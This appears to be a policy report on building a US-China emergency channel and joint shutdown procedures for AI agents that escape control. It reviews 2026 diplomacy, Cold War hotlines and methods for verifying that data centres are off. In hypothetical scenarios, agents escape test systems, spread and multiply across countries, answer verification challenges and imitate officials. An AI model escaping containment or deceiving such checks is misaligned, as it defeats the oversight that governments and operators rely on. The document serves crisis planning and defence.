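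One result from the Biden period that survived is the affirmation by Biden and Xi, in Lima on 16 November 2024, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is useful because it makes an automated launch during a confusing AI crisis a little less likely. But neither side can verify that the other is complying, and the statement covers only what a government allows its own systems to do. It also doesn't give officials a contact to call when someone else's AI agents are in their networks.

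Mythos, the Anthropic model that appeared in spring 2026, alarmed officials in both governments enough to restart the talks. Before Trump's state visit to Beijing in May, officials quietly explored reviving the idea of an emergency channel. At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue between their governments, and by July the two sides were planning a first meeting for September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Fudan University (2026) judged that the summit had made the two countries' handling of AI more pragmatic and that the long-term prospects for cooperation were promising.

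*China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (Global Times, 2026) reports China's commerce ministry's announcement that the first dialogue took place during the eighth round of US-China trade negotiations. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Bessent led the dialogue. Both have direct access to their presidents, and their teams already meet often, so this was probably the quickest way to start. But it also made officials whose main job is to negotiate over tariffs, soybeans and rare earths responsible for AI warnings.

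### One agreement under two names

The leaders confirmed the plan in Washington at the end of that week. The White House announced a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in a fact sheet quoted in AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). According to the fact sheet, the two leaders had agreed to use the term SI instead of AI. But the Chinese foreign ministry announced a "China-US AI Dialogue", The Straits Times reported.

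Otherwise the two texts are nearly the same. Both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a promised bilateral communication channel for incidents. The White House expected the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese version, which also appears in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), put it in November.

The difference in names looks more political than practical. Trump later said that Xi likes the term "super intelligence", but Chinese statements have kept using "artificial intelligence". If the new term simply replaces "artificial intelligence" in American documents, both texts cover the same events. But if an ordinary agent running on a middling model were shutting down hospitals, an American duty officer might reasonably wonder whether that counted as a "super intelligence" incident, because the published texts don't define the term.

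They also leave out which agencies are responsible, when a warning is due and what it should contain. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in comments to AFP whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would communicate for each side.

Chinese commentary has been more specific than either government. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, quotes a person involved in the negotiations as saying that the two sides had very little time in September and so would take up the specifics in November. The article calls for them to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what to share, and what happens to a side that doesn't report. It also calls for a common definition of a serious risk, which is sensible because the two sides can't coordinate anything else without one.

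The demand for some kind of penalty goes further than anything American officials have said in public. It is evidence against the idea that Beijing only wants vague talks, though it isn't official policy.

### Did the November meeting take place?

On 10 November, seven weeks after the Washington summit, Bessent, the American official in charge, told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the two countries were still establishing the warning channel. He also expected them to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik.

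EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) summarised his plan as one in which each side would warn about incidents involving its own models. If that is the actual rule, it has a large gap, because the two sides may not know or agree on who must warn. Hugging Face knew within days what its attackers had done, but not which model they ran on. A government in that position wouldn't know whether it or its rival had to give the warning. And if an American company's agents were running on a Chinese open-weight model, each government could claim that the other should have called.

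Xinhua's report on the evening, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), covered the dialogue but not the warning channel. That may be only an editor's choice. But nine days later, after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) also left out the channel, though it included Xi's remarks on AI safety.

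The American side made two other announcements after the meeting. According to Reuters, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action, so that SI could not launch one by itself. This would extend the Lima statement well beyond nuclear weapons. Xinhua's account of the meeting includes only Xi's general statement about human control, so Bessent is so far the only source for the military commitment.

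Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that nobody had explained what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both governments had confirmed 27 November as the date of the exchange, and that preparations were being made through the trade negotiations. On 24 November Abiri argued in the Chinese business publication Caixin that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. It is unconfirmed whether the meeting took place. Neither government has announced that the incident channel is open, so it is safest to assume that it isn't.

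The channel's dependence on the trade talks is worrying even if the meeting went well. The trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, and China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures over the American chip restrictions of 16 November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. If the trade talks collapsed, He and Bessent would have to keep this channel open while closing the others. They could do that, but the history of US-China relations isn't encouraging.

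### What made the Moscow hotline useful

The best-known crisis line connects Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct line in June 1963 and had it running by the end of August. They used a teleprinter rather than a telephone because written messages gave leaders time to think and left less room for mistranslation. Operators tested the line every hour.

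The US-Soviet hotline's first serious use, in the Six-Day War of June 1967, was close to what an AI channel would have to do. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson sent aircraft towards it. He used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft's purpose was to investigate, not to join the war. The message worked because it explained an alarming act early, and because Moscow could check it against what Soviet forces in the Mediterranean saw the aircraft do.

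Even that hotline did not reach the White House when the war began. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, later recalled his surprise at learning on the first morning that it ended in the Pentagon. Technicians had to extend it.

Washington and Moscow also wrote down when to call. In a 1971 agreement, each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of war. Because the promise covered unexplained incidents, a government had to call even if it did not yet know what had happened. The US-China incident channel has no public rule of this kind.

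Governments would probably learn of an escaped AI less directly than of a nuclear accident. Nuclear weapons belonged to the two governments, so their own officers would usually be the first to learn of an accident. The first people to learn of an escaped AI will probably work for a company or for the AI's victim.

### When Beijing did not pick up

On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter about 110 kilometres from the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died, and the damaged American plane made an emergency landing on Hainan without permission. The two presidents had a hotline, set up in 1998, but most of the communication went through diplomats, and the American ones struggled for hours to reach anyone senior in Beijing. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days and released them after Washington delivered a carefully worded letter of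 regret.

Part of the delay was probably due to uncertainty about what had happened. A second Chinese pilot said the American plane had turned into Wang's, while the Americans said Wang had flown too close. Chinese leaders had to rely on reports from a military unit that had good reason to blame the Americans. In either country, a warning about an escaped AI would likewise start with the people who may have let it escape.

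China has deliberately closed channels during disputes over Taiwan. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled talks between military commanders, defence policy talks and meetings on safety at sea, and suspended cooperation on drugs and climate change. The two presidents agreed to resume high-level military contacts only in November 2023, about 15 months later. In July 2024, China suspended arms-control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan.

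The third case came during that gap. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between the two defence ministers, and Beijing declined. China's defence ministry later said the shoot-down had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue. Washington also withheld contact as a penalty that week, when Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing because of the balloon.

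None of these cases shows that Beijing would ignore a warning about a rogue AI. In 2023 the Americans wanted to talk about a Chinese balloon they had just shot down. China would have much more reason to answer a call about escaped AI agents, because it would need the information to protect its own hospitals. But the cases do suggest that a channel is least dependable after a quarrel, and asking China to shut down data centres as part of a warning could well cause one.

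Military contacts between China and the United States had improved by late 2026. A working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and naval officers discussed safety at sea in Shanghai in the days around the Shenzhen summit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). These meetings build habits that could help in an AI crisis, although their reported subjects were encounters at sea and in the air and the general risk of miscalculation.

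### Why a hotline can look like a licence

Beijing objects to crisis channels partly because a reliable hotline, by making collisions less dangerous, makes it easier for American ships and surveillance aircraft to keep operating close to China's coast. Washington regards these patrols as its right under international law, but China wants them to stop. Chinese critics have compared such arrangements to giving a seat belt to a speeding driver. Li Shangfu, then defence minister, made the same point at a conference in Singapore in June 2023, when he said the best way to avoid incidents was for other countries' ships and aircraft to stay away from China's waters and airspace.

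This reasoning has some merit, because people do take more risks when they expect a mistake to have milder consequences. But American patrols continued through the 15 months when Beijing refused military talks, so the refusal doesn't seem to have restrained the United States much.

Applied to AI, the objection would be that a warning line lets American companies keep running dangerous tests on very capable agents and call Beijing afterwards. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, made a milder version of this objection, saying that the United States seems to want joint management of the risks while it keeps its technological advantage. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes him alongside Trump's remark on 20 November that "Whoever wins SI wins". A Chinese official who heard both parts of Trump's message might well ask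 whether the guardrails were meant to prevent a disaster or to let the Americans develop AI faster.

Still, the parallel with patrols is weak in one important way, because the Pentagon sends its aircraft towards China deliberately, while no company wants its agents to escape. China's own laboratories could also be the next to have an accident. Tsinghua CISS, a Chinese think tank, argues that mistrust between the major powers is itself a reason to keep AI channels open, since each could easily misread an AI-enabled cyber incident as deliberate escalation.

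So the objection is more likely to affect Beijing's terms than to stop it from joining. It would explain why Beijing might want penalties for late reports and rules that apply before release, since both shift some of the burden back to the country that takes the risk.

American officials could also object that a Chinese agency could use the channel to pass off an attack as an accident.

### One warning, step by step

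In this hypothetical case, engineers at an American AI company discover on a Friday evening that their agents have left a test system and are running on servers in several countries, including China. The table shows how the news would reach Xi and how a reply would get back to the company.

| Step | What has to happen | Public rule? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Laboratory | Staff decide that the escape is serious and report it outside the company | Partly. California's 2025 law allows 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
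| 2. Federal government | The report reaches an agency that can judge it | None naming one agency for a cross-border AI emergency |
| 3. Decision to warn | Someone decides that Beijing should know | None on what counts as an incident |
| 4. Contents | Officials agree on what the message may reveal | None |
| 5. Sending | A named office sends the message | None on the office, its hours or the language |
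| 6. Receipt | A Chinese office confirms receipt and has engineers check the claim | None |
| 7. Head of government | The warning and the first findings reach Xi | None |
| 8. Reply | Beijing answers, even if only to say that it is still checking | None |

The first step looks the best covered, but the California deadlines were not written for an outbreak that spreads within hours. OpenAI took far longer than 24 hours to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

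The second step got weaker during 2026. In July the Trump administration presented Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for reports of software flaws, as a broad system of coordination. By mid-August it had become a tool for sorting reports and removing duplicates, according to Faegre Drinker (2026), an American law firm. The White House also said it had completed a framework defining which frontier models its rules cover, but did not disclose its contents or reviewers. Secret procedures may exist for some of the empty rows too. Those would help American staff who know about them, but not a company's night shift that has never seen them, and Beijing couldn't take them into account in its planning.

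Officials who have learned the procedure may also have left by the time it is needed. KJZZ reported that Trump replaced the White House's cyber director in November amid growing technology outages.

To illustrate with invented numbers, if each of the eight steps took an hour and a half, Beijing's reply would arrive after 12 hours. By then, agents that doubled in number every three hours would be 16 times as numerous. If each step had a 90% chance of working at the first attempt, all eight would do so only about 43% of the time. Practice could greatly reduce the delay and improve the chance of success, which is why operators tested the Moscow line every hour.

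Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* puts much of the blame for such failures on fragmented bureaucracies. It says that without agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise a response, the leaders' endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process". It accepts that distrust and rivalry matter more. But the two problems make each other worse, because a Chinese official who gets no answer for ten hours can't tell whether the silence is deliberate or the Americans are just disorganised.

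If the agents escaped from a Chinese laboratory instead, the first report might come faster. Since November 2025, Chinese rules have required operators of critical infrastructure to report a serious cybersecurity incident within one hour, and most other network operators within four. But those reports go mainly to the cyberspace regulator and the police, while a vice premier and the commerce ministry handle the AI dialogue with Washington. Someone would have to pass the information on to them, and local officials may prefer to call the incident a technical fault.

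The channel between the US Treasury and He Lifeng's staff does not include the armed forces. The Chinese military might already be detecting intrusions from American addresses while Treasury officials were still drafting a message. The two defence ministries have their own telephone line, but the choice of counterpart is awkward. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* notes that Washington has long avoided treating China's defence minister as the counterpart of its own defence secretary. If a warning reached only the trade negotiators, Chinese commanders could prepare for an attack even though another part of their government already knew the intrusions were accidental.

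The presidents could skip most of these steps by calling each other. They met three times in 2026 and expected to meet again in Miami in December, so a call is more plausible than it was in 2001 or 2023. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But each president would still need someone to tell him that the agents had escaped, and engineers on both sides would need to know whom to contact after the call.

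## What preparations would make a joint response easier to accept?

A call between the two presidents would achieve much more if their engineers already knew what to send each other. Four preparations would help, each by addressing a different reason a government might refuse to take part. Agreed forms of evidence would help a government that doubts the warning to assess it. Small reciprocal steps would let it test a partner it doesn't trust, and verification would show whether the partner's computers are really off. Backup systems would reduce the damage to its own country from taking part.

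Most of this work has to happen before a crisis. Even the short 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate, according to Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*.

### Agreeing on evidence

A government can send a false warning in good faith. In spring 2026, an American military analyst used an AI chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were assembling to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Chinese business news site Huxiu recounts the incident in *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), citing CNN, which had four sources. The Pentagon declined to comment.

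A standard warning about rogue AI agents could list when and where someone first saw them, which model they seem to run on, which addresses they use and what slows them down. It could also give a confidence level for each item and mark which findings a person has checked. The other side could then search its own machines for the same traces.

If the government sending a warning wanted to keep its full logs secret until engineers had repaired the flaws, it could first send a cryptographic fingerprint of the logs, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. Once it released the logs, the other government could confirm that nobody had changed them since the warning. But the fingerprint couldn't prove that the original logs were true.

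By late 2026 neither government had published a format like this. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo said that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would also need a common threshold for notifying each other and, probably, dedicated technical staff. According to Huxiu's article, the two sides still disagree over who decides what counts as a serious threat, and Beijing insists on reciprocity so that Washington can't define it alone. One way around this would be to require each government to reply when the other judges a threat serious, without requiring it to shut anything down.

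An agreed list also tells a forger what to forge, so the receiving side would still need to find traces of its own.

### The Year 2000 centre

The United States and Russia once prepared together for false alarms about missiles. In January 1995, a research rocket launched from Norway had looked like an American nuclear missile on Russian radar. As 2000 approached, officials feared that computers unable to handle the new date might trigger a false warning of an attack. The two presidents had already agreed on a permanent joint warning centre in Russia. Garamone (1999) reported in *Russia, U.S. to Set Up Joint Early Warning Center* that Washington proposed a temporary centre because the permanent one couldn't be ready in time.

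Eighteen Russian officers worked beside Americans at the Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability, on an air force base in Colorado, from 21 December 1999 to 16 January 2000. Each crew had three officers from each country and two American translators. If American sensors detected a launch, the officers would discuss it and tell Moscow over a dedicated telephone line.

They could share only seven facts about a launch, including its time, starting point and direction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* (2000). The centre also had a clear threshold, covering only launches of 500 kilometres or more. It detected three Russian missiles fired at Chechnya, but they fell short of that distance and didn't count.

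The danger's fixed date gave officials a deadline, and neither country could blame the other for the danger. The centre cost only $4.5 million, and nobody had to switch anything off. It also revealed few secrets. The Americans shared processed data but not the raw readings, and the Russians supplied no electronic data to avoid revealing their system's strengths and weaknesses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Staff Missile Center*.

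Even so, the project nearly failed. Russia left the talks in spring 1999 over NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, and the defence ministers did not sign the agreement until 13 September (Disarmament Diplomacy, *US-Russia Y2K Centre*, 1999).

Nobody knows whether the centre would have worked in a real alarm. According to the US military news service DVIDS, a Pentagon official said after the New Year that the centre had not had to process any relevant incidents. Geoffrey Forden of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology doubted that Moscow would rely on American information when relations were tense. Fox News (2015) reported that he thought Washington should instead help Russia repair its own warning system.

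Steinbruner's *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance* covers a period in which the permanent centre never opened. The American and Russian presidents signed an agreement in June 2000, but a new American administration put it under review, and the two sides were also stuck on details such as Russian taxes. A year later, the building was reportedly abandoned.

An AI crisis would be harder in several ways. Satellites can detect a missile launch within minutes, but the traces of an escaped agent may be in a foreign company's logs and take days to interpret. Nobody would know the date of an AI escape in advance, so staff might wait for years with nothing to do. The officers in Colorado only had to help prevent a mistaken attack, while in an AI crisis a government would have to be convinced by the evidence to damage its own economy.

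Steinbruner also warns that filtered information can create suspicion instead of reassurance. The permanent centre's reports would have left out the margins of error, making it hard for Russia to compare them with its own data. Russian experts preferred to start with detailed information about a third country that worried both sides, such as Iran. For AI, the two governments could start with agents that criminals had used against both countries. Sharing the full logs would reveal less about either country's laboratories and give the engineers some practice.

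### Checking that computers are off

A government can prove fairly convincingly that a known data centre has stopped by cutting the power, including the batteries and generators, while the other side's inspectors watch. Barnett describes this as a last resort for countries that don't trust subtler monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, also consider a complete shutdown reliable, because an operator can cut the power to every chip in a facility from a single point. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as usable now, but reports that the most demanding audits, designed to detect active deception, aren't yet feasible.

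Each country would need inspectors already living in the other, because a team that left Beijing for Virginia at the start of a crisis would take most of a day to arrive.

Remote checks would be faster. Cameras and electricity meters could help confirm that a site is switched off. For a site that stays on but loses its outside connections, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the data centre's link to the outside world. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) proposes measuring the electric current that chips draw. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, which may fail to answer in time if they are busy with undeclared work. This method tells the auditor whether a chip is in use, but not what it is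 computing.

These methods mainly guard against a dishonest government or company. A rogue AI that controlled the machines might be able to answer the challenges itself, so cutting the power would be safer than trusting a reply from the chips.

Nobody has solved the separate problem of proving that no hidden copy is running. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find a data centre with about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because it needs unusual cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. If the owner is hiding it, even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape detection. The largest open-weight models need only about eight to 16 chips to run, so a copy could run unnoticed in an ordinary data centre that both governments know about.

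Ownership records don't account for every chip. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave around a million untraced. Those chips could fill tens of thousands of servers, each able to run such a model.

Barnett explains that a government can't prove it has deleted a model partly because ordinary training leaves many saved copies on different chips. A developer could also secretly extract a copy from supposedly secure hardware much more easily than an outsider could.

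The two governments should promise only that certain named sites are switched off, because they can check that. If AI agents later appeared elsewhere, the agreement could require a search without treating the discovery as proof of cheating. A dishonest government could exploit this by moving its best models to a military site that foreign inspectors can't enter. Barnett sees such sites as a serious obstacle, but points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START arms-control treaties despite deep distrust.

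### A graded plan

Suppose rogue agents have reached data centres in both countries, and the two governments have already agreed on a small first step. Each isolates four named sites for six hours, leaving the machines on so that engineers can study them. The governments then exchange proof of the isolation and decide whether to continue.

| Stage | What both governments do | How either could cheat | What would make cheating harder |
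|---|---|---|---|
| Before a crisis | Exchange lists of large data centres and install monitoring equipment | Leave out the most valuable sites | Satellite images and chip sales records |
| Start | Cut four sites off from outside networks at the same moment | Offer unimportant sites, or move urgent work elsewhere first | Each side chooses two of the other's four from the list |
| Next six hours | Keep the sites isolated and search them | Keep a hidden connection or tamper with the monitors | Inspectors and measurements of traffic |
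| Exchange of proof | Share monitoring records and traces of the agents | Forge traces, or use the other's records for spying | A fixed list of facts, checked against each side's own logs |
| Decision, two hours later | Reopen, repeat or extend to 20 sites each | Exaggerate the danger to keep the rival's sites closed | Automatic reopening unless both agree to continue |

The automatic reopening matters especially to China, which might otherwise fear a halt that only Washington could end. But it also lets either government block an extension of the halt, even if the agents are still in the machines. Each country should be free to keep its own sites closed for longer.

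Letting each side choose some of the other's sites is also risky, because Washington could pick the data centre where a Chinese company was training its best model, and Beijing could do the same to an American company. Requiring the side that chooses a site to show traces of the agents there would help, and the six-hour limit would reduce the harm from a bad choice. Isolating equal numbers of sites might also be unfair if one country's sites were much larger, so the governments might prefer to isolate equal shares of their computing power.

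A successful first step should raise trust, but the increase depends on how likely a dishonest partner would be to complete the same step. Suppose each government is 50% confident that the other is honest, short of the 60% needed in the first shutdown example. If an honest partner would complete the step 90% of the time and a dishonest one only 30%, success raises confidence to 75%, which is enough to proceed. But a dishonest partner might behave well at first to gain a bigger advantage later. If it would complete the step 80% of the time, success raises confidence to only 53%, which is still too low.

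Small steps also take time. If the agents outside the closed sites doubled every three hours, there would be more than six times as many after the first eight hours. The plan therefore suits a slow outbreak, or one in which the first eight sites contain most of the agents. In a faster outbreak, the governments would have to practise the small steps in advance and begin with a larger step.

Neither government has announced such a plan. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) describes their new dialogue as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary arrangement to reduce secrecy and misunderstanding, with no means of enforcement or verification. Barnett suggests that the two countries could begin by telling each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their systems have become. Locations would be easier to share than capabilities,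 since satellites can already see the largest sites.

### Backup systems

Hospitals with paper procedures and local copies of patient records can keep working through a network shutdown. Shops can accept offline payments up to a limit, and cloud companies can rehearse which services to restart first. In the first shutdown example, halving the damage a government does to itself by taking part lowers the trust it needs to join from 60% to 50%.

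A government can make these preparations without anyone else's agreement, and they also help in ordinary accidents. Jackson expects damaging AI accidents to happen regularly because companies are adding unpredictable agents to already complex systems. In that case, a country that reached advanced AI second could overtake the leader if it was better at limiting the damage.

Some of this exists in 2026, such as emergency generators, but companies have not prepared well for AI agents. Jackson cites a survey by the consultancy Deloitte in which only one in five firms already using AI said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

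Restoring a backup can also restore the agents, if engineers saved it after the agents got in. Engineers need older copies kept offline, and time to check them. A country with excellent backups might also be more tempted to refuse a joint response, because it might decide that it could survive without helping its rival.

The two governments could agree to keep a few connections open for hospitals and payments during a shutdown. This would make a shutdown much easier to accept, but a rogue AI might use the same connections to spread, and either government might hide its own traffic there. Engineers would have to keep the exceptions few and watch them closely.

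### What Chinese and American experts propose

The unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University began in October 2019. They are perhaps the closest thing to the back channel that RAND's players wanted, although the participants can't commit their governments to anything. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson suggests ways to decide which causes of a military AI crisis to deal with first, and three other participants respond.

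Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, proposes that the two countries develop a common classification of AI failures and incidents, define terms such as "accidental/unauthorized disruption," and agree on procedures for communicating when a military AI system has unintended effects. To guard against faked messages, they would also agree on ways to authenticate text and voice, and promise not to imitate each other's officials with AI. Authentication is more useful here than the promise, because a rogue AI could imitate officials regardless of what the governments had promised.

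Sun Chenghao, one of the Chinese participants, wants crisis channels to include technical ways to tell a system failure from a deliberate attack. He also suggests joint crisis simulations. These would include Chinese players, which RAND's Robot Insurgency lacked.

Xiao Qian, also from the Chinese side, puts more weight on politics and calls rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward". Xiao wants both governments to say which subjects are too sensitive for cooperation, stop adding to that list, and work together on the rest. This view is understandable after years of widening American technology controls. But the Year 2000 centre suggests that governments can set up a narrow procedure before they trust each other, at least if it requires little of either side and both can see the danger coming.

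Most of these proposals concern military systems, but Kahl says the two countries should also explore cooperation on loss of control. Some Americans have been working on that unofficially. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren said they planned to take up the subject again at the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026. In *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, Benjamin Jensen of CSIS wants a standing official channel that would let leaders find out whether an alarming signal reflects "official policy, machine error, or malicious manipulation".

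### Objections to preparing together

Planning with a rival can show it where to attack. Kahl acknowledges that the openness needed to build confidence could expose weaknesses or help spies, and Russia had the same worry in 1999. A list of hospitals that can't cope with an hour offline would be especially dangerous. The governments can keep lists like that to themselves and share only the facts needed for a particular step. Steinbruner argues that a country unwilling to give up any secrecy is unlikely to get much reassurance. That seems right, but the governments should share information about data centres and past incidents before anything about hospitals.

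Cooperation could also make officials too confident. They might see eight dark data centres on their screens and forget the copies running elsewhere. As Koopmanschap and Barten point out, monitoring that can't find hidden sites covers only the computers that governments choose to reveal. A centre that never handles an emergency might also look reliable only because nobody has tested it. Unannounced drills would expose some faults, especially if each side sometimes sent the other deliberately incomplete evidence. Officials would have to label these messages clearly as exercises so that a drill didn't set off a real crisis.

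The third objection is that consulting the other government could delay a measure that has to happen at once. An agreement shouldn't require consent for anything a government does on its own territory, so either country could close its infected data centres immediately and explain afterwards. The case for waiting is stronger for measures with effects abroad, since acting alone would probably fail against an AI that had already spread around the world, as Vermeer found.

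Speed could still matter against a weaker AI, or one confined to a few foreign sites. The governments could set a deadline, perhaps two hours, for answering a warning. After that, the government that sent the warning could act without waiting longer, but it would still have to name its targets and limit the damage. A government looking for an excuse to attack its rival could abuse this rule by sending a warning and letting the deadline pass.
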